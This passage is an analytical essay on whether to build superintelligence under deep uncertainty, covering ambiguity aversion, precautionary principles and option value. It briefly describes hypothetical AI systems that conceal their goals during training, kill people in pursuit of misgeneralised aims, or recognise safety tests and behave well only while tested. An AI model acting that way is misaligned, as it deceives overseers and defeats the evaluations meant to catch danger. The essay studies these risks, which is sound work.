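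Alexander wasn't sure what the best version of Cowen's argument was, so he answered three possible versions. In one, people should treat a danger as having no chance of happening until somebody proves it. Alexander compares this with the early days of COVID, when doctors found no studies of whether the new virus could spread between people and announced that there was "no evidence" that it could, though they also had no evidence that it couldn't. When nobody can prove something either way, people have to make a best guess, and Alexander's guess in 2023 was a 33% chance that AI would cause human extinction. He complained that Cowen's phrase "distant possibility" could mean 33% or 1%, and that Cowen had not defended any particular number.

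The political scientist James Fearon asked how anyone can usefully define something that people cannot currently conceive of. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) similarly reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real risk.

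Alexander is a little unfair to Cowen, who expected a lot of bad disruption and had a separate argument about the end of the calm. But Alexander's criticism fits one step in Cowen's post, where he goes from "no one can foresee those futures" to treating extinction as too remote to weigh much. Ignorance can't support that step, because it is as much a reason to doubt a very low estimate of extinction risk as a high one.

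### Which past cases to compare with

Cowen might also have meant that new technologies have a good safety record. By Alexander's count, people have made perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture, and none of them killed everyone. He then offers a different record, the about a dozen times when a more intelligent species arose from an earlier one, as *Homo erectus* did from *Homo habilis*. Each time, the earlier species died out.

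A simple way to turn a record into a forecast is Laplace's rule of succession. If something has happened s times in n cases, the rule gives the chance of it happening in the next case as

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

The formula gives 1/102, or about 1%, for the inventions and 13/14, or about 93%, for the species, taking twelve out of twelve. With the values in the worked example, a person who trusted the record of inventions would build, while one who trusted the record of species would refuse. They would disagree only about the reference class, the group of past cases to which the new one belongs. Writers on the forum LessWrong call this kind of exchange "reference class tennis".

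Both records have problems. If an invention had killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it, so people could only ever have found a record without one. In the record of species, some of the earlier ones may have gradually evolved into the later ones rather than being wiped out.

Past inventions mostly did what people used them for, so they are the better comparison if a superintelligence would do the same. If it would pursue its own aims, and do so better than people can, the species look closer. Choosing between these comparisons requires an argument about how AI systems work, and anyone who can make that argument is no longer reasoning from ignorance.

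### Why counting possibilities doesn't work

Listing more possible outcomes of building superintelligence doesn't make human extinction less likely. Alexander mostly reads Cowen's remark that all the possibilities are distant as assuming that it does, so that if extinction is one of a hundred listed outcomes, its chance is 1%. By that reasoning, someone could push the chance that the aliens on the starship kill everyone below half a percent just by adding other possibilities to the list, such as that the aliens are scientists, missionaries or long dead.

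This relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that a person with no more reason to believe one possibility than another should give both the same probability. The philosopher Hilary Greaves explains the problem with it in *Cluelessness* (2016). Suppose you know only that someone will take a book from a shelf and that each book has a cover of a single colour. The principle gives red a probability of 1/2 if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but 1/n if they are the n possible colours, even though you know the same things about the shelf in both cases.

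The same thing happens with superintelligence. If we treat "people survive" and "people die out" as two equally likely possibilities, extinction gets 50%. If we split survival into a golden age, a world much like today's and a world run by machines, and give all four possibilities equal probability, extinction falls to 25%. If we instead split only extinction, into a plague, a war and the loss of farmland to machines, it rises to 75%.

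Alexander himself makes a version of this mistake at the end of his reply, where he writes that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it 50%. Someone totally uncertain whether superintelligence will bring a golden age, kill everyone, or do something in between would then have to give each outcome 50%, which adds up to 150%. His own 33% estimate doesn't depend on this rule, because he reached it by thinking about AI in particular.

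Greaves would keep the principle of indifference. It gives the right answer for a coin when someone knows only that it has two sides, and statisticians rely on something like it when they analyse medical trials. But it works only for possibilities that are alike, and "people survive" and "people die out" are not alike in the way heads and tails are.

### Inferring disaster from ignorance

The opposite of the safe uncertainty fallacy is to argue that because nobody knows what a superintelligence would do, it will probably kill everyone. People who argue this often reason that only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter contain living people, so a system that rearranged matter in some unknown way would almost certainly leave nobody alive. But, as with Yampolskiy's remark about unsafe ways of reaching a goal, the number of bad possibilities doesn't determine how likely they are.

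Refusing to build because nobody can rule out disaster is a different position, and it isn't a fallacy. A person can think disaster unlikely and still refuse. Hunt and Yampolskiy's demand for more than probabilistic confidence is an example of this position, since it concerns how much risk to accept.

Much of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is about how nobody can foresee what an AI system will end up wanting. But they claim that the end result is predictable even though the path to it isn't. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes two of their illustrations. Nobody knows which numbers a lottery player will choose or which will come up, yet all that uncertainty "adds up to a very strong prediction" that the player will lose. Nobody can work out where each molecule of an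 ice cube will be after ten minutes in hot water, but anyone can predict that the ice will melt. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Soares say they don't know when or how a disaster would come, but still think it an easy call that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone.

Their reasons are about how training works. Alexander's *Book Review* of 2025 says their main comparison is with evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread an organism's genes, but it produced people who want food, sex and status, many of whom now use contraception. Nobody could have predicted that from the selection pressure. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to go wrong in the same way, and illustrate this with Mink, an imaginary chatbot trained to keep users engaged. If Mink became superintelligent and wanted exactly that, it would cage people and make them chat all day. A small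 complication in its training might lead it to prefer artificial users and kill the real ones, and a slightly larger one might lead it to prefer strings of nonsense to any conversation.

The book doesn't predict which goal the system will get, but claims that nearly all the likely goals lead to the same result. Whatever the goal, living people are unlikely to be the best means of achieving it, and a powerful enough system could take the resources they live on. Unlike Cowen's agnosticism, this is a forecast, and the institute wants a treaty against building superintelligence because of it.

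A serious objection to the forecast is that nobody knows how likely training is to produce each kind of goal. People can predict that an ice cube will melt because they know from physics how likely the different arrangements of molecules are, and in nearly all of them the ice has melted. They can predict that a lottery ticket will lose because the organisers set the odds. Developers train systems on human writing, reward some behaviour, look at the results and train again, so the goals they get are not a random draw from all possible goals. Evolution is only one example of selection going astray, and unlike developers, it had no intention to check its results against. Without probabilities for the goals that training produces, the claim that nearly all possible goals are fatal is another count of possibilities and doesn't show that a fatal outcome is likely.

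Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that good behaviour so far proves little. In their story, Mink lies about what it wants while people can still retrain it. Rendall and colleagues agree that many different goals could produce the behaviour that trainers reward, but conclude that it is still uncertain whether a superintelligence's goals would conflict with human ones. That seems right. The objection means disaster is no longer nearly certain, but it doesn't make disaster unlikely. Alexander guesses that the institute puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 95–99%, and his own estimate is under 25%. Someone who lowered their estimate from 95% to 20% because of the objection would still be above the break-even point in the worked example.

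It is also hard to justify a very low probability of disaster. Alexander considers the argument that AI would have to become smarter than humans, spread through the economy, and then become more powerful than people, with each step uncertain. If each step had a 40% chance of happening within ten years, given the one before, the chance of all three would be 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6%. He thinks an estimate below 5–10% for a full disaster in the next decade requires some contrivance.

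### Cluelessness

James Lenman raised a more general version of the problem in 2000. He argued that people are clueless about nearly all the consequences of their actions, and so cannot use consequences to decide how to act. One of his examples, which Cowen discusses in *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism* (2006), is a commander choosing between two beaches for the D-Day landings. The choice may decide the war, but nobody has any idea which beach is better. The only known difference is that landing at one will break a dog's leg. Lenman doubts that the dog's injury is much of a reason to choose the other beach, given how much else depends on the choice.

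Greaves thinks ordinary cases of this kind are harmless. Suppose you stop to help an old woman across the road. That delays other people by a few seconds, which changes who meets whom and which children people conceive, and one of the descendants may be a dictator. But not helping her could lead to a dictator in exactly the same way. Say that one of your two options leads to a future worth V and the other to a future worth W, and that both ways round have the same probability, q. The expected difference between helping and not helping is then

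q(V − W) + q(W − V) = 0.

Many independent unforeseen effects, each as likely to be good as bad, won't cancel out in practice, because the size of their total tends to grow with the square root of their number. But their expected total is zero, so the choice between building and refusing depends on the effects one can foresee.

Ignorance about superintelligence would favour neither building nor refusing if it were symmetrical in this way, but it isn't. The possibility that a superintelligence kills everyone has no counterpart if nobody builds one, and neither does the possibility that it cures diseases or prevents a nuclear war. Both options carry some danger of extinction, but the dangers have different causes, and people know different things about them.

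Greaves calls this kind of case complex cluelessness. Someone has reasons to expect one option to have much better long-run consequences, other reasons to expect the same of the alternative, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is a charity that gives out mosquito nets. The nets save children's lives, but they also change the size of the population, and people reasonably disagree about whether that is good or bad. She doesn't think inconclusive arguments on both sides oblige anyone to treat the two options as equally likely to be better.

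She tentatively suggests that a person in this position should hold a set of probabilities. In the worked example, someone whose estimates of the chance of disaster run from 2% to 40% would value building at anywhere from 98 (at 2%) to 60 (at 40%), compared with 90 for not building. Some of these probabilities favour building and others favour refusing, so this person needs a further rule for choosing.

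Burch-Brown (2014), in *Clues for Consequentialists*, replies to Lenman that we can expect some patterns of action to turn out better than others, even if nobody can trace the effects of a single act. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* adds that it may still be possible to form a reasonable opinion about a very hard question.

Cowen's own answer to Lenman fits badly with what he wrote about AI seventeen years later. He thought that if the commander learns one beach would be better in a windstorm, he should choose that beach even if a windstorm is very unlikely, because even a slight idea about a major consequence is enough to break a tie. He also wrote that someone who claims to have "no idea" whether a policy will work would still accept some bets on it and refuse others, so they have a rough probability in mind. He allowed that some events might have no probabilities, but thought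 people usually have some idea even then.

By that standard, a slight reason to think that superintelligence would cause extinction ought to count heavily, but a slight reason to expect enormous benefits ought to count too. Whether one outweighs the other therefore depends on what people know about such systems, such as how training shapes their aims and how reliably a capable system achieves its aims. That evidence is patchy, and some of it favours building while some favours refusing.

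### Who has to prove what?

When neither side can prove its case, people tend to argue about who has the burden of proof. Hunt and Yampolskiy want companies to prove that their systems are safe. Many others want to see proof of danger before anyone gives up the benefits.

It may be impossible to prove in advance that superintelligence is dangerous. In the 1930s, the physicists Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein could tell President Roosevelt which materials would sustain a nuclear chain reaction and why. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) gives reasons why nobody can do the same for superintelligence. A route to extinction that people can describe in detail wouldn't take superhuman intelligence to find. A convincing argument would probably lead people to prevent the disaster it described. And those who could work out a detailed route are mostly, and wisely,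 reluctant to publish it. Proving safety is no easier, because it would require reliable knowledge of what a trained system aims at. If either side has to provide proof, that side will lose the argument.

In *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), Cowen suggests that people worried about AI offer a different kind of evidence by spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options, which pay out if share prices fall far enough. The journalist Tom Chivers had objected that he expects AI to boost the economy enormously, with some chance that it kills everyone, and that betting against the market would pay in neither case. Cowen answers that most of the bad scenarios include a period of visible catastrophe when people could still collect the money. He suspects that worriers don't buy the options because they don't really think it will be so bad. The columnist Matthew Yglesias reports in *The economy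 could survive a downtick in A.I* (2026) that most of the investment advice he has had from people worried about AI safety was optimistic, such as "buy Nvidia", and that it paid off.

This is a reasonable challenge to anyone who predicts a gradual disaster. It is weaker against Yudkowsky and Soares, who don't expect much warning. It also tests whether worriers believe what they say, and they could be right even if they don't believe it.

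Most people tend to wait for firmer evidence before acting on warnings of catastrophe. Alexander admits doing this with claims about falling sperm counts. Waiting has prevented many drastic responses to disasters that never came. Fear of overpopulation led to the forced sterilisation of millions, and a more serious global response would have been far worse. But waiting also left the United States unprepared for COVID. Alexander thinks AI deserves an exception, partly because people could not easily react to a superintelligence after it had gone wrong.

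A burden of proof is a rule about what to do when the evidence doesn't settle a question. Criminal courts presume innocence because they consider it worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one, regardless of how many defendants are guilty. The burden for superintelligence can also be set by comparing how bad the two mistakes would be. In the worked example, wrongly building loses 90 and wrongly refusing loses 10, so builders should have to show that the chance of disaster is below 10%. Someone who agrees with Cowen that the present course is about to get much worse might value that course at only 50. The two mistakes would then be equally bad, and neither side would have more to prove.

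## How should one choose when no probability can be trusted?

If the decision can't wait, someone whose estimates of the chance of disaster fall on both sides of the 10% break-even point still has to choose. Economists have mostly studied rules for such choices by asking people to bet on coloured balls.

### Ellsberg's urns

Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) describes two experiments that readers can try on themselves. In one, the first urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. The second holds 100 red and black balls in a proportion you aren't told. You win $100 if you draw a ball of the colour you bet on.

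With either urn, most people don't mind which colour they bet on. But most would rather draw from the 50–50 urn, whether they bet on red or black. No probabilities can explain this. If you think the unknown urn gives red less than a 50% chance, you must think it gives black more than 50%, so you should prefer that urn when betting on black.

Ellsberg's other experiment used a single urn with 30 red balls and 60 balls that were black or yellow in unknown proportion. He asked people to choose between bets A and B, then between C and D.

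| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (unknown) | Yellow (unknown) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People very often prefer A to B and D to C. Each time they pick the bet whose odds they know, which are 30 in 90 for A and 60 in 90 for D. But C pays the same as A, and D the same as B, unless the ball is yellow, in which case C and D both pay $100. So anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D.

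This reasoning is the sure-thing principle, which says that an event in which two options give the same result should not affect the choice between them. The statistician Leonard Savage made it one of the axioms of his theory of rational choice in 1954. People who obey Savage's axioms choose as if they had a definite probability for every event, so Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty does not apply to them.

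Ellsberg collected his answers informally, though he cites a very similar experiment by John Chipman that supports them. He was more impressed that many people kept to their choices after he showed them that those choices conflicted with the axioms. Savage was one of them "when last tested by me", Ellsberg wrote. Others, including the economist Paul Samuelson, said they would follow the axioms.

The answers also contradicted Knight, who had imagined nearly the same comparison. He thought a person who didn't know the proportions would have to bet as if the colours were equally likely.

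Ellsberg's explanation was that people care about both a probability and the quality of the information behind it. He called poor information quality ambiguity, and expected it to be high when evidence is scanty or unreliable, or when informed people disagree widely. Superintelligence clearly meets the last condition, since informed people's views on the risk of extinction range from "distant possibility" to near certainty. Ambiguity aversion, the preference for known probabilities over unknown ones, is not universal. A small minority in Ellsberg's experiments preferred the urn with unknown odds.

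### Two builders

Suppose two builders, Ruth and Karl, both value success at 100, the present course at 90 and disaster at 0. Ruth is sure the chance of disaster is 8%. Karl knows only that it is between 1% and 30%, and his best guess is 8%.

If they go by expected value, both should build, because building is worth 92 and not building 90. Karl's range makes no difference to this, as long as his 8% is an average of all the probabilities he considers possible, weighted by their plausibility. If he found every figure from 1% to 30% equally plausible, the average would be 15.5%. Building would then be worth 84.5, and he should refuse without needing any special rule. A builder who reports the single likeliest figure, when much worse ones are also plausible, may be understating the risk, but that is a mistake about what to believe rather than how to choose. Suppose from here on that Karl's 8%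 is a properly weighted average.

*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, by the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler (1986; final version 1989), sets out a rule that treats Ruth and Karl differently. Someone with too little information to settle on one probability keeps a set of them, works out the expected value of each option under every probability in the set, and judges the option by the lowest result. That person then chooses the option whose lowest result is highest, which is why economists call the rule "maxmin".

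This explains the choices between the two urns. The unknown urn may contain no red balls, so the lowest expected winnings from betting on red there are $0, compared with $50 from the 50–50 urn. The same is true for black.

For Karl, the expected value of building is 99 if the chance of disaster is 1% and 70 if it is 30%. Under the maxmin rule he values it at 70, which is less than 90, so he refuses. Ruth considers only one probability, so she still values building at 92 and goes ahead.

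The maxmin rule is very cautious. In this example, Karl must refuse whenever the top of his range is above 10%, even if his best guess is 2%. A single pessimistic expert whom he couldn't dismiss would be enough to make him refuse.

Leonid Hurwicz, another economist, proposed a rule that gives some weight to the best case as well. Write w for the weight on the worst case, where w is between 0 and 1. Applied to Karl's range of expected values, the rule makes building worth

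w × 70 + (1 − w) × 99 = 99 − 29w.

This is at least 90 only if w is at most 9/29, or about 0.31, so Karl builds only if he gives the best case more than twice as much weight as the worst. If he had no idea of the probability, the worst and best cases would be 0 and 100, and he would build only if w were at most 0.1.

Hurwicz's rule makes no use of Karl's best guess. Ellsberg proposed a rule that does, in which a person mixes the best guess with the worst case according to how confident they are in the guess. If Karl's confidence is c, building is worth

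c × 92 + (1 − c) × 70 = 70 + 22c,

so he builds only if c is at least 10/11, or about 0.91. He needs to be that confident because building is only 2 points better than refusing on his best guess, but 20 points worse in the worst case.

Ruth and Karl agree about the values and have the same best guess. Karl's ignorance leads him to refuse only if he gives the bad end of his range more weight than his best guess already gives it, which is to say only if he is ambiguity averse. If he isn't, he has no more reason to refuse than Ruth has. If he likes ambiguity, as a few people do with the urns, he has more reason to build than she does. So when the choice can't be postponed, and the best guess already takes account of everything the builder knows, unpredictability counts against building only through ambiguity aversion. (When the choice can be postponed, Karl may also gain by waiting to learn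 more.)

Even ambiguity aversion affects the choice only when the range includes the break-even probability. If Karl's range were 1% to 9%, building would be better throughout, and if it were 12% to 40%, refusing would be. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a choice objectively rational if it is at least as good as the alternative under every probability in the range. With a range of 1% to 30%, neither building nor refusing meets that standard. Refusing is at most "subjectively rational", the paper's term for what the maxmin rule recommends.

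### Is it reasonable to be ambiguity averse?

If reason required everyone to be ambiguity averse, people who want to build under deep uncertainty would be making a mistake, not just acting on a different preference. If ambiguity aversion were itself a mistake, Karl's ignorance would give him no reason to refuse.

The main argument against it is that it counts the same possibility twice. Ellsberg imagines a follower of Savage losing patience with someone like Karl, whose 8% estimate already takes into account the possibility that the chance of disaster is 30%. If Karl thinks that possibility deserves more weight, he should raise his estimate, and otherwise he has no grounds for acting as though it does.

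Someone who dislikes the unknown urn can avoid the ambiguity by tossing a coin and betting on red if it lands heads and black if it lands tails. This gives exactly a 50% chance of winning, whatever the urn contains. Ellsberg ruled this out by fixing the colour in advance, but he mentions that Howard Raiffa ran versions with students that allowed it.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory assumes a liking for such hedges. Under one of their axioms, called uncertainty aversion, a person who finds two options equally good will find a mixture of them at least as good as either.

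The coin helps with the urn because every ball that loses a bet on red would win a bet on black. Karl has no bet that would win if everyone died. If he tosses a coin to decide whether to build, his worst case is 80, halfway between the 70 for building and the 90 for refusing. That is worse than simply refusing, so the coin argument doesn't show that he is being foolish.

The opposing argument is that some probabilities are too poorly founded to act on. The philosopher Jon Elster, quoted in Cass Sunstein's *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), pointed out that one could get a political scientist to state a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but he doubted that anyone would consider acting on it.

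Ellsberg has his cautious chooser give a similar reply to a follower of Savage. The chooser would act on their best guess if they were betting pennies, but when the stakes are high they also want to know how badly things could reasonably be expected to go. They aren't pessimists, because they don't expect the worst. They prefer options that do tolerably well whichever estimate turns out to be right, even if those options look slightly worse on their best guess. Ellsberg saw no obvious reason to think such people would do worse in the long run, though with superintelligence there may not be a long run in which to test this.

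I think these arguments show that ambiguity aversion is allowed, which is less than showing that it is required.

Ellsberg claimed no more than that. He found neither side's case compelling and allowed that some people might prefer to stress the hopeful possibilities instead. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that anyone whose choices satisfy their axioms acts as if following the maxmin rule. But uncertainty aversion is one of those axioms, so the proof can't show that anyone ought to be averse to uncertainty.

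The reply that the dispute is "only preference" is therefore still largely right, but the preference need not be about risk. Karl may be as willing to take risks as Ruth, and he would build if he had a reliable figure of 8%. His refusal also depends on the evidence. Suppose research narrowed his range from 1–30% to 6–9% and left his best guess at 8%. Building would then be worth at least 91, so he would go ahead even under the maxmin rule, whereas someone who refused an 8% chance of disaster out of risk aversion would still refuse.

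*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) separates these two grounds for attending to the worst case and argues that ambiguity aversion supports precaution less well than risk avoidance, which is giving worse outcomes extra weight even when the probabilities are precise. On the second ground, Ruth could also refuse, even though she knows the odds. If the paper is right, the best case for precaution doesn't depend on unpredictability, and people who say the dispute is about risk tolerance are closer to the truth than Karl's example suggests.

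### The precautionary principle

In law and politics, people who want to guard against the worst case usually appeal to the precautionary principle, which has many versions. The United Nations' World Charter for Nature of 1982 holds that when "potential adverse effects are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed", which is almost exactly the argument against building superintelligence. The Rio Declaration of 1992 is milder, saying that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A 1998 statement by environmentalists at Wingspread, Wisconsin, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity, as Hunt and Yampolskiy put it on AI companies.

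In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts the mild versions of the principle as truisms. People buy smoke alarms, for example, without being certain of a fire. He objects to the strong version, which demands strict regulation of any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argues that this version gives no guidance because it forbids doing nothing as well as acting.

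A government that demands very long trials of new medicines protects patients from harmful ones, but other patients die waiting for medicines that would have saved them. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. Sunstein thinks people overlook these harms of precaution partly because they mind losses more than missed gains, and partly because they imagine that nature is safe until someone interferes with it.

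The same objection applies to superintelligence. Refusing to build it might lead to deaths that its cures would have prevented. Nobody can rule that out either, so the strong principle forbids refusing too.

Sunstein's objection defeats a rule that treats every possible harm alike. A defender of precaution can reply that human extinction is much worse than a late cure, and limit the principle to the very worst outcomes. In his 2024 article, Sunstein writes that strong precautions could be justified if AI might cause a catastrophe and nobody can assign it a probability. But he sees serious problems with this approach if avoiding the worst case is very costly or risky, creates new risks of unknown size, or gives up enormous benefits, which he calls "miracles".

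### Do Gardiner's conditions hold for superintelligence?

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to specify when it makes sense to choose the option with the least bad worst case. In his example, option A means you either receive $100 or get shot, and option B means you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the probabilities, B is the sensible choice.

But it isn't always sensible to choose like this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares an option that yields 7 or 6 with one that yields 15 or 5. Going by the worst case means giving up a possible 15 to avoid losing a single point. In *Ethics and Global Climate Change*, Gardiner (2004) therefore limited the principle to cases that meet three conditions, which he took from John Rawls, and he later added a fourth. As the encyclopedia lists them, they are:

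1. Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. The people choosing care relatively little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The options they reject could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes they consider are realistic.

Superintelligence meets the condition about probabilities fairly well. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found no consensus on the best way to model AI risk. Nuclear engineers can break a reactor accident into smaller failures, estimate the probability of each and combine the results, as an American study did in 1975. This works because they can list most of the ways a reactor might fail. Nobody can do that for general-purpose AI systems in open-ended settings, and researchers have few ways to assign probabilities to the catastrophic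 scenarios they describe.

The outcomes are also realistic enough. Gardiner asks only for a credible threat, and many AI researchers take the risk of extinction seriously. But the enormous benefits are credible by the same standard, so this condition doesn't favour either side.

Extinction is clearly unacceptable, but a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might cause it even if no one builds superintelligence. Because refusing to build also carries this risk, the condition about unacceptable outcomes doesn't support refusing. The worst outcome is the same either way, so a rule based only on the worst outcome can't decide between building and refusing. People would have to compare how likely extinction is on each course, but the rule was meant for people who can't estimate those probabilities.

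The maxmin rule can still compare the two courses, because it uses ranges of probability. So far Karl has treated the present course as worth exactly 90. Suppose he is unsure about this too, and thinks its expected value could be anything from 60 to 95. He then counts the present course as 60 and building as 70, so he should build. If he is instead confident that the present course is worth at least 80, he should still refuse.

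Someone who wants to refuse on these grounds therefore needs to know that the present course is fairly safe. People have decades of experience with nuclear weapons and much longer experience with disease, so they may reasonably think they understand those dangers better than superintelligence. But Ellsberg warned that a rule like his favours carrying on as before, sometimes "even perhaps at high risk", and that people may be confident in the familiar course because they ignore some of its dangers.

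The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. When Gardiner applied his principle to climate change, he could point to estimates that stabilising emissions would cost about 2% of world production. The economist Thomas Schelling had calculated that a permanent loss of that size would delay the doubling of Americans' income from 2060 to 2062. People plausibly care little about two years' growth compared with a possible catastrophe.

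People could give up vastly more by never building superintelligence. If success is worth 100, Bostrom's life expectancies of 1,400 years with superintelligence and 40 without it make not building it worth about 3. Even under the maxmin rule, Karl would value building at 70 and go ahead. He would refuse only if his range for the probability of failure reached above 97%, as it would if he felt unable to dismiss Yudkowsky and Soares.

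People who are content with the world as it is, or who doubt that a superintelligence would bring such benefits, may care little about the gains. For those who also think the present course is safe enough, Gardiner's principle supports refusing to build one. Others who are no more willing to take risks could reject that conclusion because they value the outcomes differently. Gardiner makes a similar point about climate change, where he thinks critics of the principle are often really arguing that its conditions aren't met.

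*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes that Gardiner's principle captures what people find sensible, even in standard environmental cases, and suggests that a variety of precautionary practices from navigation capture it better. If that is right, a builder whose situation does not meet Gardiner's conditions might still have good reason to take precautions short of refusing to build.

Delay also meets the condition about gains much more easily than refusal does, because someone who waits ten years gives up only ten years of the benefits. That is still a heavy loss for people who will die in that time.

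## When does uncertainty give even a risk-neutral builder a reason to wait?

Ruth and Karl both put the chance of disaster at 8%. If they go by the average outcome and have to decide today, both should build. But if the decision can wait, Karl may have a reason to wait that Ruth doesn't, even if he doesn't mind risk or ambiguity.

Ruth is sure of her 8%. Suppose Karl's 8% is the average of two possibilities that he thinks equally likely: the system carries either a 1% chance of disaster or a 15% chance. Building now is worth 92 to both of them, compared with 90 for the present course. If Karl could first find out which kind of system he has, he would build the 1% system, which is worth 99. He wouldn't build the 15% system, which is worth only 85, and would keep the 90 instead. Finding out first is therefore worth

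½ × 99 + ½ × 90 = 94.5,

which is 2.5 more than building now. So Karl should wait if waiting costs him less than 2.5. If both possibilities were 8%, he would be in Ruth's position. He would build whatever he found out, and waiting would gain him nothing.

The 2.5 is the option value, the gain from postponing an irreversible choice until one knows more. Although Karl is risk neutral here, meaning he judges each option only by its average result, his ignorance still gives him a reason not to build yet.

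### Forests and ring roads

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced this idea in 1974, in a paper about whether to develop a piece of wild land. Henry reached a similar result in *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974), while studying a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace every uncertain quantity with its average will make irreversible choices too often, even if they are risk neutral.

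The mistake is easy to make. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits that it was the habit of "generations of benefit/cost analysts, including the present author". He restates the 1974 model in a form that fits Karl's case. Write B for the value of building, which depends on facts that Karl doesn't yet know, and N for the value of not building. Then

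option value = E[max(B, N)] − max(E[B], N),

where E means the average over the possibilities. Someone who learns first takes the better option in each case and then averages, which gives Karl 94.5. Someone who decides now averages first and then takes the better option, which gives 92. The difference can never be negative, because a person who has learned something is free to ignore it.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest that its owner could clear for farmland. The owner knows what the crops are worth, but not whether the forest contains valuable genetic information. If the owner waits, keeping the forest is worth 320 in total if it turns out to contain the information and 60 if it doesn't, while clearing it later is worth 140 either way. The owner can then keep the forest in the first case and clear it in the second,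 a choice that is lost if the forest has already been cleared, because it can't be restored.

The chapter adds that waiting is also better than promising to preserve the forest forever, as long as clearing it might turn out to be the better choice. The same goes for superintelligence. Suppose the more dangerous of Karl's two possibilities were 29% instead of 15%. The average would then be 15%, so building now would be worth 85, and he would refuse if he had to decide today. But finding out first would be worth 94.5, which is 4.5 more than refusing forever. Option value therefore counts against a permanent ban as well as against building at once.

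### When waiting gains nothing

No research programme will tell Karl for certain which system he has. A more realistic test might flag 70% of dangerous systems and also, wrongly, 20% of safe ones. Imagine 200 cases like Karl's, half of them dangerous. The test flags 70 dangerous systems and 20 safe ones. Among those 90, the average chance of disaster is

(70 × 15% + 20 × 1%) / 90 = 11.9%,

so Karl should not build a system that the test flags. Among the 110 that it passes, 30 are dangerous, the average chance of disaster is about 4.8%, and building is worth about 95.2. Karl gets 90 in 90 of the cases and 95.2 in the other 110, which averages about 92.85. The test has gained him about 0.85, roughly a third of what certainty would.

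A slightly worse test would gain Karl nothing. If it flagged 50% of dangerous systems and 40% of safe ones, the chance of disaster for a flagged system would be 8.8%, which is still below 10%, so he would build whatever the result. The test would also gain him nothing if dangerous systems recognised it and behaved well during it, so that it flagged them no more often than safe ones.

How long a delay is worthwhile depends on how much value is lost each year. If a year of waiting loses 0.5 on average, Karl can justify waiting up to five years for a certain answer, but only about 20 months for the result of the 70% test.

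A risk-neutral builder has a reason to wait only if four conditions hold. The harm must be irreversible or very hard to undo, because otherwise the builder could build the system, see what happened and switch it off. The builder must be able to learn something before building. The expected benefit of learning it must exceed the expected loss from delay. And what the builder learns must be able to change the decision, so a company that will launch its system whatever the tests show has no reason to wait for the results.

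Extinction is irreversible, but delay can also do irreversible harm. The OECD makes this point about climate change. A government that waits for better science avoids spending money it can't recover, but the warming it allows in the meantime can't be reversed. The deaths of people waiting for a superintelligence's cures are irreversible too, so Karl has to count them against waiting.

The OECD also argues that option value still matters under deep uncertainty, as long as waiting may reveal something about the unknown probabilities. If nothing can reduce the uncertainty, there is no point in waiting. The hardest of the four conditions to judge is therefore whether builders can learn enough about superintelligence before they build it.

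### Learning by waiting and learning by using

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply this reasoning to AI across a whole economy. In their model, a risk-neutral planner decides when each industry should switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some industries that have adopted it will be unable to switch back.

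In their numerical example, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Each year without a disaster lowers the planner's estimate of that chance, which by their formula falls to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40. The planner therefore lets the least dangerous industries adopt the technology early and the others as the estimate falls. Full adoption takes about 40 years.

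One might expect the planner to hurry if the new technology were better. In fact, when Acemoglu and Lensman raise its growth rate from 2.6% to 3.8% a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so faster growth raises the stakes. It also makes the future benefits so large that getting them a little later matters less. (When the possible damage is small compared with what the technology produces, the result reverses and faster growth speeds up adoption.)

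This supports the general case for caution, but it is hard to apply to superintelligence. The disasters they consider include disinformation, mass unemployment and cyberattacks, and cost between one and five times what an industry produces. Extinction would also end the output of every industry that had not adopted the technology. It may also be impossible to introduce a superintelligence to one industry at a time.

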